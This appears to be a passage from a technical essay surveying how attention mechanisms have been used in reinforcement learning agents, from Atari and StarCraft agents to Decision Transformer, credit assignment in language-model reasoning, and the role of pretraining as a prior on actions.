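"Deep Attention Recurrent Q-Network" (2015) concluded that its agent generalized better than DQN, but tested it only on the games it had trained on. The attention weights made the agent easier to inspect. In Seaquest, the version with soft attention attended to the oxygen gauge and then, as the submarine rose, to the submarine.

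### Relations between objects

In *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues (2018) used self-attention to compare the objects in a scene. They designed a puzzle called Box-World, a room of 12 by 12 pixels with colored keys and locked boxes. Each key opens a lock of its own color and works only once. Most boxes contain another key, and one contains a gem. Opening a wrong box ends the level, so the agent has to plan which boxes to open.

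Their agent passes the image through two convolutional layers and treats each position in the output as an entity, tagged with its coordinates. Self-attention compares each entity with all the others, and a small network then chooses a move. The control agent replaces the self-attention with three to six blocks of convolutional layers. Both agents trained on levels that required opening one to four boxes.

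| Test | With self-attention | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Levels like those in training | over 98% solved | under 75% |
| Solutions of 6 boxes | over 88% | 5% |
| Solutions of 8 and 10 boxes | over 88% | 0% |
| Key and lock pairs never needed in training | 97% | 13% |

The attention agent scored higher and generalized far better, and Zambaldi and colleagues report that it also learned from fewer samples. The deepest control agent had twelve layers of 3 by 3 filters, enough for information to cross the whole room, but a convolutional network has to learn the relation between a key and its lock separately for different distances and directions. Self-attention applies the same comparison to every pair of positions. One attention head learned to link each key to the locks it could open.

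Zambaldi and colleagues compare such a design with the built-in assumptions of older logic-based agents, which form a bias that "guides (and restricts) the search for good policies". Attention restricts the search by using the same comparison rule for all positions, but any two positions can still interact.

Box-World suits this bias unusually well. The same researchers also trained both designs on seven short exercises from the strategy game StarCraft II, with 10 billion steps each. The table gives average scores, with those of a top-ranked human player for comparison.

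| Exercise | With self-attention | Control | Human grandmaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to a beacon | 27 | 27 | 28 |
| Collect mineral shards | 196 | 187 | 177 |
| Find and defeat Zerglings | 62 | 61 | 61 |
| Defeat Roaches | 303 | 295 | 215 |
| Defeat Zerglings and Banelings | 736 | 602 | 727 |
| Collect minerals and gas | 4,906 | 5,055 | 7,566 |
| Build Marines | 123 | 120 | 133 |

Both agents far outscored earlier ones on most exercises, but self-attention made a large difference on only one. Self-attention's advantage in generalization was also uncertain. When agents trained with two soldiers had to control five, results varied widely between runs, and the advantage shrank in larger networks.

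### A bottleneck for Atari

In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (2019), Mott, Zoran and colleagues built an agent whose policy network receives information about the screen only through attention. A convolutional network with its own memory turns each frame into a grid of 27 by 20 positions, with 120 content values at each. An LSTM produces four queries from its previous state, before it receives any information about the new frame. Each query assigns attention weights to the 540 positions and returns one weighted average. The four averages contain 736 values in total, including position information, compared with 64,800 content values in the grid.

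As in the original transformer, every position carries a fixed code for its location. A query can therefore match a kind of object, and the location code in the result gives the LSTM the object's position. A query can also match a location and return whatever is there.

They trained a separate agent for each of 57 Atari games and compared them with agents that used a deeper convolutional network without attention. On a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is human level, the attention agents had a median score of 407.1%, compared with 284.5% for the convolutional agents and 45.0% for convolutional agents with an LSTM.

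Results varied widely between games, which the median does not show. The attention agent did better than the convolutional agent on 26 games, worse on 26 and the same on five. It scored 546.5% against the convolutional agent's 8.5% on Seaquest and 1,138.9% against 50.9% on Amidar, but 12.3% against 5,885.2% on Chopper Command and 0.7% against 307.4% on Tennis. The agents also differed in their convolutional layers, so the gains and losses cannot be attributed to attention alone.

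A narrower test changed only the source of the queries. On seven games, the full agent scored a median of 541.1%, compared with 274.7% for a version that used the same queries at every step. The fixed-query version did worse on six of the games and better on Seaquest, where enemies appear in a regular pattern. Both versions passed their input through the same bottleneck, so the full agent's gain came from choosing what to read based on the state of the game, rather than from reading less.

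The agent was also easier to inspect. Setting all weights below a tenth of the largest one to zero did not reduce scores in four games, so the bright areas on an attention map show most of what the agent used. In Ms. Pac-Man, its attention followed possible future paths. When Mott and colleagues pasted an extra fish into Seaquest at a time and place not seen in training, the agent attended to the fish and fired at it. This suggests that the agent had not simply memorized the sequence of enemies, but the experiment is a small test of generalization.

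### Ten patches and 3,667 weights

People absorbed in a task can miss things in plain sight, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020) built an agent with a severe form of this blindness. The agent works in four steps.

1. It shrinks each frame to 96 by 96 pixels and cuts it into 529 overlapping patches of 7 by 7 pixels.
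2. It computes self-attention between all the patches, with keys and queries of only four numbers each. Each patch's row of attention weights acts as a vote, and the agent adds up the votes that every patch receives.
3. It keeps the ten patches with the most votes and discards everything about them except their coordinates.
4. An LSTM with 16 units receives these 20 numbers and chooses an action.

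The agent has 3,667 weights, of which 1,184 produce the 529 by 529 table of votes. Tang and colleagues describe this as a way to shrink the search space, because a few parameters generate a large table but cannot produce most possible tables. Of the papers on these agents, theirs states the restriction account most directly.

Backpropagation can't pass through the selection of the top ten patches, so the agent was trained with an evolutionary method called CMA-ES. In each round, the method tests 256 randomly varied copies of the agent and shifts the average weights toward those of the best copies. It also tracks how each pair of weights should vary together, which takes about 13 million numbers for the agent's 3,667 weights. It would take about 22 trillion for one of the competing agents, which has 4.7 million weights.

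In a car-racing game, the agent averaged 914 points, compared with 903 and 906 for two much larger agents. In a shooting game where the player dodges fireballs, it averaged 1,125, compared with 1,092 for the best competitor, a small lead given that scores typically varied by more than 500 between games. It matched the best earlier agents' scores with less than a thousandth as many weights.

There is little sign that the agent needed less experience. In the racing game, it reached the required score of 900 within 1,000 rounds of evolution. Each round used 4,096 episodes of up to 1,000 steps, so training could have taken about 4 billion steps.

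Its clearest advantage was in generalization. Tang and colleagues changed the look of the racing game without retraining any of the agents.

| Agent | Original | New colors | Black bars at the sides | Red blob in the background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 901 | 655 | 166 | 446 |
| Genetic algorithm | 859 | 442 | 675 | 833 |
| Standard reinforcement learning (PPO) | 865 | 505 | 615 | 855 |
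| Ten patches | 914 | 866 | 900 | 898 |

The world-model agent first learns to compress and reconstruct frames, so it probably encodes scenery irrelevant to driving. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose changes that suit an attention-based agent. When they added a second road beside the real one, their agent drove on the wrong one. When they replaced the grass with random noise, its score fell to −58.

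They then trained new agents from scratch in the noisy version, but these always selected patches of noise, never the road. The agents scored 452 with five patches, 577 with ten and 660 with twenty. A tighter bottleneck helps only when the agent can find the right patches, and here it lowered the score. A later variant, in *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects* (2025), attends to *proto-objects* instead of fixed patches, which gives it fewer and smaller tokens with more information about what each one contains.

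### Transformers as memory

The agents described so far apply attention to the current observation and either use an LSTM for memory or have none. A transformer can instead attend to past observations, as a language model attends to earlier words. Parisotto, Song and colleagues (2019) found in *Stabilizing Transformers for Reinforcement Learning* that a standard transformer barely learned.

They tested their agents on DMLab-30, a set of 30 three-dimensional environments, many of which require memory. On the scale in the table, a random policy scores 0 and a human 100. Every network in the table trained for 10 billion steps.

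| Network | Weights | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, three layers | 9.25 million | 99.3 |
| Standard transformer | 28.6 million | 5.0 |
| Transformer with reordered normalization | 28.6 million | 107.0 |
| Gated transformer, thin | 22.4 million | 111.5 |
| Gated transformer | 66.4 million | 117.6 |

In the standard transformer, layer normalization changes the signal after every attention or feedforward step. Parisotto and colleagues moved it to the input of each step, so the signal has a path from the first layer to the last that normalization does not alter. This change alone raised the score from 5.0 to 107.0 with the same number of weights.

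They then replaced each residual connection with a gate. If x is the signal entering a step and h is a candidate computed from x and the step's output, the new signal is

(1 − z) · x + z · h

where z is a learned number between 0 and 1 for each entry. The gate includes a constant of 2 that pushes z down at the start of training. If its other terms are near zero, z is about 0.12, so each step initially passes on about 88% of its input unchanged.

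Parisotto and colleagues suggest that this helps because the network starts out reacting mainly to the current observation. An agent usually has to learn simple reactions, such as how to move, before it can benefit from remembering where it has been. A poor start also does more harm than in supervised learning, because an agent that acts badly collects bad data. In a maze that requires memory, gated networks with the constant learned much faster than identical networks without it. The constant does not change what the network can compute, so the gain came entirely from easier training.

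The gated transformer learned faster than the LSTM and finished with higher scores. Its lead was largest in environments that require memory. In a task where a simulated robot has to find and remember a sequence of buttons, an LSTM trained for twice as long did not catch up. This fits the explanation that attention widened what networks could represent, but agents could not use the added capacity until Parisotto and colleagues solved the training problem.

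### StarCraft and Dota

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes AlphaStar, one of the largest reinforcement learning projects of the period. AlphaStar achieved a rating above 99.8% of ranked human players. It applies self-attention to a list of visible units, such as soldiers and buildings, and DeepMind (2019) compared this part to the relational agents of the previous year. An LSTM handles the sequence of observations over time.

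AlphaStar's transformer for the units was small, with three layers, two heads per layer and vectors of 128 numbers, according to *Perceiver IO* (2021). AlphaStar also used a *pointer network* to choose which units to command. A pointer network uses attention weights over its inputs as the probabilities of selecting each one, so it can choose from a list of any length.

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of this architecture by training networks to imitate human games and measuring how often they beat a built-in opponent. Those tests show how much attention helped with imitation, but not how much it reduced trial-and-error search.

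Attention did little to narrow the range of strategies AlphaStar tried. Each step has about 10^26 possible actions, and a useful plan may depend on thousands of steps in the right order. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units does worse at first if it experiments with aircraft, so it would be very unlikely to discover a good air strategy by itself. Vinyals and colleagues therefore first trained AlphaStar to imitate human games, which alone placed it above 84% of ranked players. During reinforcement learning, they rewarded it for following strategies sampled from human games and penalized it when its choices differed too much from the imitator's.

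*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team game Dota 2 in April 2019. Its network has no transformer. It processes information about up to 189 units, pools everything into a single vector and passes that vector to one LSTM layer, which contains 84% of the network's 159 million weights. The step closest to attention comes at the end, when the network chooses a target by combining the LSTM's state with a separate vector for each unit.

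Here, too, people narrowed the search by other means. A game has about 20,000 steps, and the actions and their settings could combine in up to 1.8 million ways. Hand-written filters removed actions that made no sense at the moment, such as an attack with no target nearby, which left an average of 8,000 to 80,000 combinations, depending on the character. Scripts bought items and chose which abilities to improve. The agent also earned small rewards for gaining gold or damaging buildings, so it got feedback before the game ended. In a smaller experiment with rewards only for winning and losing, agents still learned to beat a scripted opponent, but they needed far more play.

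### Attention as a way to scale

Several of these researchers proposed attention as a way to make learning more efficient, but did not claim that reinforcement learning needed it to scale. Sorokin and colleagues noted that DQN took 12 to 14 days to train on one GPU. Others had already spread the work over many machines, but Sorokin and colleagues argued that this was probably not the most efficient solution. *Deep Reinforcement Learning framework for Autonomous Driving* (2017) includes attention in its design for driving agents, on the grounds that recognition needs only a small part of the sensory input. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) recommends more work on relational and object-based mechanisms.

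Zambaldi and colleagues argued that large agents need too much experience and fail after minor changes to a task, which suggests that they overfit and that a better inductive bias should help. Parisotto and colleagues attributed the benefit of transformers to their capacity, since they can grow very large and use the extra size when data is plentiful.

Berner and colleagues instead attribute their success mainly to scaling up existing methods, with thousands of GPUs over ten months. Their agent, OpenAI Five, used an LSTM and reached the top level of a complex game without self-attention. But they gave it a prepared list of units and their properties instead of pixels, partly because rendering every frame would have multiplied the computation many times. The agent therefore never had to learn which parts of a screen contain the relevant objects, the task for which most of the attention agents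 had used their selection mechanisms.

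## 2021 to 2026: Whether reinforcement learning needs attention of its own

Since OpenAI Five, developers have combined reinforcement learning and transformers in language models. They first train a transformer to predict text, which they call *pretraining*, and then improve it by rewarding good answers. This leaves three plausible answers to whether reinforcement learning needs its own attention mechanism.

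One view is that the question is settled, because a transformer can already attend to everything it has read and done within its context length. Agents would then need more data and computation, not another way to select inputs. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) attributes language models' abilities to pretraining followed by further training, typically by reinforcement learning. *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that the resulting models do well on hard problems in mathematics, coding and decision-making by agents.

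Another answer is that attention solves a memory problem, while the main difficulties of reinforcement learning are exploration and *credit assignment*, which means tracing a delayed reward to the actions that earned it. Attention can retrieve only what the agent has already experienced, so it can't supply a first success.

The remaining answer is that reinforcement learning needs a restriction on the actions and plans an agent tries, which pretraining supplies. A model that has learned to predict human text already tends to take sensible steps before it receives any reward. Attention would then matter only because it helps networks learn from text, and any other network that was equally likely to take sensible steps would work as well.

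### Decision Transformer

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) treats *offline* reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from recorded episodes, as a prediction problem. Its transformer receives three tokens for each step, representing the state, the action and the *return-to-go*, the sum of the rewards from that step onward. If an episode earns rewards of 0, 2 and 3, its returns-to-go are 5, 5 and 3.

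The model learns to predict each recorded action from the tokens before it, much as a language model predicts the next word. To use it, a person specifies a high return. The model chooses an action, reduces the requested return by the reward it receives, and then chooses the next action.

Chen and colleagues tested credit assignment with a task called Key-to-Door. The agent starts in a room with a key, passes through an empty room and reaches a door, which gives a reward only if the agent picked up the key. They trained on episodes of random actions, which succeed 3.1% of the time. The table gives success rates after training.

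| Training episodes | Decision Transformer | Copying only successful episodes | Q-learning | Copying all episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 71.8% | 69.9% | 13.1% | 1.4% |
| 10,000 | 94.6% | 95.1% | 13.3% | 1.6% |

The Q-learning method, CQL, estimates the future reward of each action by passing rewards back one step at a time, and it failed to pass the reward back to the key. Decision Transformer did far better, and its attention weights were high at the steps where the agent picked up the key or reached the door. But copying the successful episodes worked just as well, so Decision Transformer's success seems to have come mostly from the label that marks an episode as successful.

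On standard simulated robot tasks, where 100 is an expert's score, Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 and CQL 63.9. Again, copying the best tenth of the data did about as well as Decision Transformer. The transformer clearly outperformed this copying on Atari games, where Chen and colleagues used only 1% of the available data. Its memory also mattered on Atari. On Pong, it scored 106.1 with a context of 50 steps and 2.5 with only the current step.

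Later work questioned whether the transformer was necessary. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes RvS, a method by Emmons and colleagues that gives the current state and desired return to a small fully connected network. RvS matched Decision Transformer on most of the simulated walking and running tasks with a small fraction of the weights. The survey concludes that the gain probably came from specifying a desired return, not from the architecture.

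Asking an agent for a high return can also lead it to choose a worse action when rewards depend on luck. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 5, while another gives 10 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. Every recorded return of 10 follows the second action, so a model asked for 10 will choose it, although its average reward is only 1.

Another weakness of Decision Transformer is that its training set needs episodes that go well from the very start, according to *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* (2023). If one episode shows a good way from A to B and another a good way from B to C, Q-learning can in principle join them, because the value of B passes back to A, but Decision Transformer cannot do this reliably. The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls this its central limitation and describes variants designed to fix it.

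### Learning everything, then asking for the best

Eric Jang made a broader case for this approach in the essay *Just Ask for Generalization* (2021). He argued that large amounts of diverse data do more for generalization than built-in biases, and that supervised learning makes much more efficient use of such data than reinforcement learning.

Jang's argument rests on how much data a single update requires. A supervised learner that knows the right action can calculate a useful gradient at once. A reinforcement learner has to estimate how good its current policy is, then how a change in its actions would affect the result, and it has to repeat this at every update. Measuring a success rate near 50% to within two percentage points takes about 2,400 trials, and a general-purpose robot might face millions of situations. Jang estimates that the number of episodes needed grows with the variety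 of starting situations multiplied by the variety of actions, though he calls this estimate hand-wavy.

He therefore proposed training one model to imitate many policies, good and bad, each paired with a description, and then asking the model for the best one. He answered the objection that search is also necessary by saying that a little search helps, but an agent should rely more on learning when search becomes too hard.

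The main doubt is whether a model can produce behavior better than any it has seen. Chen and colleagues found that Decision Transformer could exceed the best recorded return on the game Seaquest. This was a small success, since its average score there was 2.5 on a scale where a professional player scores 100. Developers of current language models follow half of Jang's advice, using supervised learning for most of the data but still using reinforcement learning afterward.

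### Memory without credit assignment

*When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest evidence that attention helps mainly with memory. It introduces two nearly identical mazes, each a long corridor with a fork at the end where only one branch leads to the goal.

In the passive version, the agent sees at the start which branch is correct and must remember it. It receives a small penalty whenever it falls behind on its way down the corridor, so it gets immediate feedback on its moves. In the active version, that information is one step to the left of the start. Stepping left helps only at the fork, so the agent must also connect a reward at the end with its first action.

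Ni and colleagues trained small transformers and LSTMs in these mazes with the same Q-learning method, for up to 10 million steps and with ten random starts. A perfect agent scores 1, and an agent without memory can score 0.5 by guessing. In the passive maze, the transformer succeeded even when it had to remember the information for 1,500 steps, while the LSTM fell below 0.5 at 250 steps.

In the active maze, both networks failed at a length of 250. The transformer had already shown it could remember for that long, and it reached the fork, so neither memory nor navigation explains its failure. It assigned credit better than the LSTM over about 100 steps, and extra layers helped at such lengths, but not at longer ones, where a four-layer transformer did no better than a two-layer one.

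The transformer's memory advantage also had limits. In an image-based task that required remembering a color, it was only slightly ahead of the LSTM, and both stayed near the one-third success rate of guessing. In most of the robot tasks that needed only a short memory, the LSTM needed less experience to learn.

Ni and colleagues also found that both networks struggled with Key-to-Door at 250 steps, the same kind of task that Decision Transformer had solved. The two studies differed more in their learning methods than in their networks. Decision Transformer received the final outcome of each recorded episode as an input, while Ni and colleagues' agents collected their own data and had to pass the reward back through their own estimates. Attention did not make up for that difference. Ni and colleagues tested only small networks and one family of learning methods, so their result doesn't rule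 out better credit assignment in larger networks.

### Credit within a long answer

The same difficulty arises when a language model writes out the solution to a problem, because each token it writes is an action. Standard methods reward or penalize all the tokens of an answer equally, according to *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026). If a 1,000-token solution fails because of one arithmetic slip, training also makes the correct steps less likely.

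Several methods use attention to distribute credit among tokens. *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* measures how much attention each token receives on average from later tokens, and gives more credit to tokens where the model seems to plan or to which it keeps returning. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) introduces FlowTracer, which treats tokens as points in a network and uses attention weights to set how much information each link can carry. It looks for the main routes from the question to the answer and concentrates training on the tokens along them. These methods use attention to select which decisions to learn from, whereas earlier attention agents used it to select what to look at.

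Attention weights are convenient because the model already computes them. But a high weight on a token shows that later tokens drew on it, not that a different token in its place would have changed the result. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* acknowledges that raw weights alone do not reveal the main routes.

Other methods test the effect of a step directly. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes VinePPO, which returns to a point in an answer, writes K new endings from there and uses their average reward as the value of that point. The credit at that point is the reward of the original answer minus this value. If the original answer earns 1 for being correct and 2 of 8 new endings succeed, the value is 0.25 and the credit is 0.75. If 7 of 8 succeed, the credit is 0.125, because success was already likely. With 8 endings at each of 500 points, one answer requires 4,000 extra endings.

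*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* reduces this work by having the model identify its own faulty step and write new endings only from there. This beat GRPO, a common method that gives each answer credit relative to other answers to the same question. *Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026) hides parts of a solution and measures how far the probability of the right answer drops. Giving more credit to the important parts added 0.8 to 1.1 percentage points on school mathematics problems, and reversing the credit made the results worse. Credit assignment can therefore be improved without using attention weights.

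### Fewer likely actions

Restricting an agent's actions can greatly shorten its search for a reward. With 20 possible actions at each of 10 steps, there are 20^10 sequences, or about 10 trillion. If only one of them earns a reward, an agent that acts at random needs about 10 trillion attempts on average to find it. If the agent starts with a *prior*, a set of probabilities for its actions, that leaves only two likely actions at each step, 2^10 = 1,024 sequences remain, and the search takes about 10 billion times fewer attempts.

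How much the prior reduces the number of attempts needed depends on how well it favors the correct actions. Suppose the two favored actions each have a probability of 45%, and the other 18 share the remaining 10%. If all ten correct actions are among the favored ones, about one attempt in 2,900 succeeds. If one correct action is not, about one in 238,000 succeeds, and if two are not, about one in 19 million. If the prior gives a necessary action a probability of zero, no attempt can succeed.

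Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, studied this dependence mathematically. They define the *coverage coefficient* C as the largest ratio between the probability that the best policy gives a response and the probability that the pretrained model gives it:

C = max π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

Here x is the question, y is the response, π* is the best policy, and π_ref is the pretrained model. If the best policy always gives the one correct sequence in the example, C is 1,024 with the strict prior and about 10 trillion without it.

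Foster and colleagues proved that an algorithm must draw at least on the order of min(C, exp(R/β)) responses from the model, where R is the largest possible reward and β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. When the penalty is weak, exp(R/β) is enormous, so the lower bound is on the order of C.

This supports the idea that pretraining supplies the needed restriction, but the bound applies to computation, not to the number of rewards the agent must collect. A method that deliberately seeks informative responses can learn from a number of rewards that does not depend on C. Common methods, which sample from the current model, lack this advantage. The proofs cover only a simple class of policies, which roughly corresponds to a network with all but its last layer frozen.

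*The Coverage Principle* addresses why pretraining would produce good coverage. Its theory shows that learning to predict the next token also pushes a model to give enough probability to the responses in its training data, even rare ones. This gives good coverage only if the data contain good responses. The usual measure of prediction error grew with sequence length in a graph-reasoning test, while the measure of coverage did not depend on length.

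Such a prior is a preference that rewards can override, like Wilson's penalty on complicated curves. It changes which behavior the agent tries first, and so which data the agent learns from, but it doesn't remove any function from the hypothesis space.

### How much pretraining is enough

Experiments that vary the amount or content of pretraining can test this idea. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, trained a transformer with a billion weights on 50 billion tokens and saved copies along the way. They then applied reinforcement learning to each copy, rewarding correct final answers to mathematics problems and answers in the right format.

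Reinforcement learning raised the score of a copy trained on only 4 billion tokens from about 2% to about 18% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For copies trained on 10 billion tokens or more, reinforcement learning alone did about as well as the standard procedure, which first trains the model on worked solutions. With fewer tokens, results depended on the random seed and some runs failed to improve. The 18% comes from a run that succeeded.

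A small calculation suggests that the starting point matters because the method needs a correct answer to reinforce. Bansal and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each question. If each answer has a 2% chance of being right, at least one of the 32 is right 48% of the time. If the chance is 0.01%, this happens 0.3% of the time. Sampling more answers was not a good substitute for a better start, since 64 answers per question led to about the same final accuracy as 5 in a separate test.

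On harder problems, adding 10 billion tokens of math-heavy text to the pretraining data substantially increased the gain from reinforcement learning. A model with four times as many weights started out better but did not gain more. This fits an explanation based on the prior, since extra mathematics makes useful steps more likely, while extra weights alone do not necessarily do so.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) showed even more clearly, in a controlled test, that the content of pretraining matters. The test trained transformers with 100 million weights on artificial arithmetic problems set in stories, such as one about animals in a zoo. Pretraining used mostly one kind of story, and the number of simple problems from a second kind varied between models. Reinforcement learning was the same for all models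 and used both kinds equally.

Reinforcement learning failed to carry the skill over to the second kind of problem when that kind made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data. At 1%, it succeeded even on problems of 20 operations, although the pretraining examples of that kind had only two operations. Reinforcement learning was most useful on problems slightly harder than those in pretraining. On problems within the pretraining range of difficulty, it made the first attempt more reliable but did not increase the chance of at least one success in 128 attempts.

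General pretraining doesn't always supply the right prior. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that under reinforcement learning, Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, settled on poor outputs when it hadn't first been trained on the required format. All its samples were so bad that ranking them gave only noise. Reinforcement learning worked much better after supervised training on the format.

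Few tests start without pretraining, and Bansal and colleagues report none from random weights. Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, came closer with a transformer of about 60 million weights, trained from scratch on 70 million tokens of text. They rewarded it when its summary of a passage helped a second, fixed model answer a question. None of their experiments improved the model's grammar, but rewards did not improve the grammar of a fully pretrained model either, so the missing pretraining may not have been the cause.

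Researchers have also tried to use reinforcement learning in pretraining. One method rewards a model for predicting the next token correctly after reasoning about it. According to *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025), the method needs a base model that can already reason.

How far a model can go beyond its prior is less clear. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) treats this as an open question and suggests that the knowledge in pretrained models could guide deliberate exploration. Bansal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning applied directly to their early copies raised both the accuracy of a single attempt and the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts. Their models could therefore find solutions that had been out of reach in practice, as long as they started with some chance of success.

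### Larger networks trained from scratch

Without pretraining, larger transformers can do worse than smaller ones in reinforcement learning, which suggests that attention's design alone does not explain how it helps agents. Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *TQL*, trained transformers of different sizes as *value networks*, which estimate the future reward of an action. They used recorded data from simulated control tasks and treated each number describing the state or the action as a token. On one group of five tasks, the average success rate fell from 46% with 0.4 million weights to 6% with 26 million.

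Dong and colleagues traced the failure to the attention weights. In larger networks, nearly all the weight went to a few tokens, and the estimated values jumped erratically between similar actions. They measured the concentration by the entropy of the weights, H = −Σ α log α. H is 3.69 when 40 tokens share the weight equally, but 0.24 when one token has 97% and the others share the rest equally, the same as for equal weight on about 1.3 tokens.

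Transformer Q-Learning adds a term to the training objective that rewards higher entropy. The strength of this term is set separately for each layer, rising when the entropy is below a target and falling when it is above. Performance improved by 43% from the smallest network to the largest, while the performance of existing methods fell by 10.6% on average over the same range.

| Value network | Average success on 25 tasks |
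|---|---|
| Transformer with entropy control (TQL) | 40% |
| Flow-matching network (floq) | 34% |
| Plain fully connected network (FQL) | 27% |
| Earlier transformer (PAC) | 24% |
| Earlier transformer (Q-Transformer) | 2% |

Large transformer value networks did not train stably without special treatment, and earlier transformer designs performed worse than a plain network. With the entropy term, a transformer performed better than the plain network. The term made attention less selective, the opposite of what one would expect if attention helped by narrowing the input. It also left the hypothesis space unchanged, so the gain came from easier training, as it did when Parisotto and colleagues added gates to their transformer agents.

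Plain networks have become easier to scale too. Dong and colleagues cite work that uses normalization, periodic weight resets, different loss functions or much deeper networks, but did not compare their method with the deeper networks. Their agents learned from fixed data, so the results provide no evidence about exploration.

### An experiment to separate the answers

Existing tests vary either the network, as Ni and colleagues did, or the starting knowledge of a transformer, as Bansal and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues did. A better experiment would vary both on the same task, and would separately control how long the agent must remember, how long rewards are delayed and how many actions it can choose from.

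An experiment to separate the effect of attention from that of pretraining would compare a transformer with a recurrent network of equal size, each with and without pretraining on the same data. Every agent would get the same number of attempts. Two further groups would isolate the effect of prior knowledge about which actions are sensible. In one, an untrained network would choose only among actions that a separate pretrained model rates as likely. In the other, a pretrained network would face the same task with the action names shuffled, which would remove this prior knowledge but keep the network's general knowledge.

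If pretrained transformers have settled the question, they should keep succeeding as all three difficulties grow, while pretrained recurrent networks fall behind. If attention helps only with memory, transformers, pretrained or not, should lead when the agent must remember for longer but lose that lead when the obstacle is the delay before the reward. If the restriction on actions is what matters, the untrained network with a borrowed list of likely actions should do nearly as well as the pretrained one, and shuffling the names should remove most of the benefit of pretraining. The choice between a transformer and a recurrent network should then make little difference.
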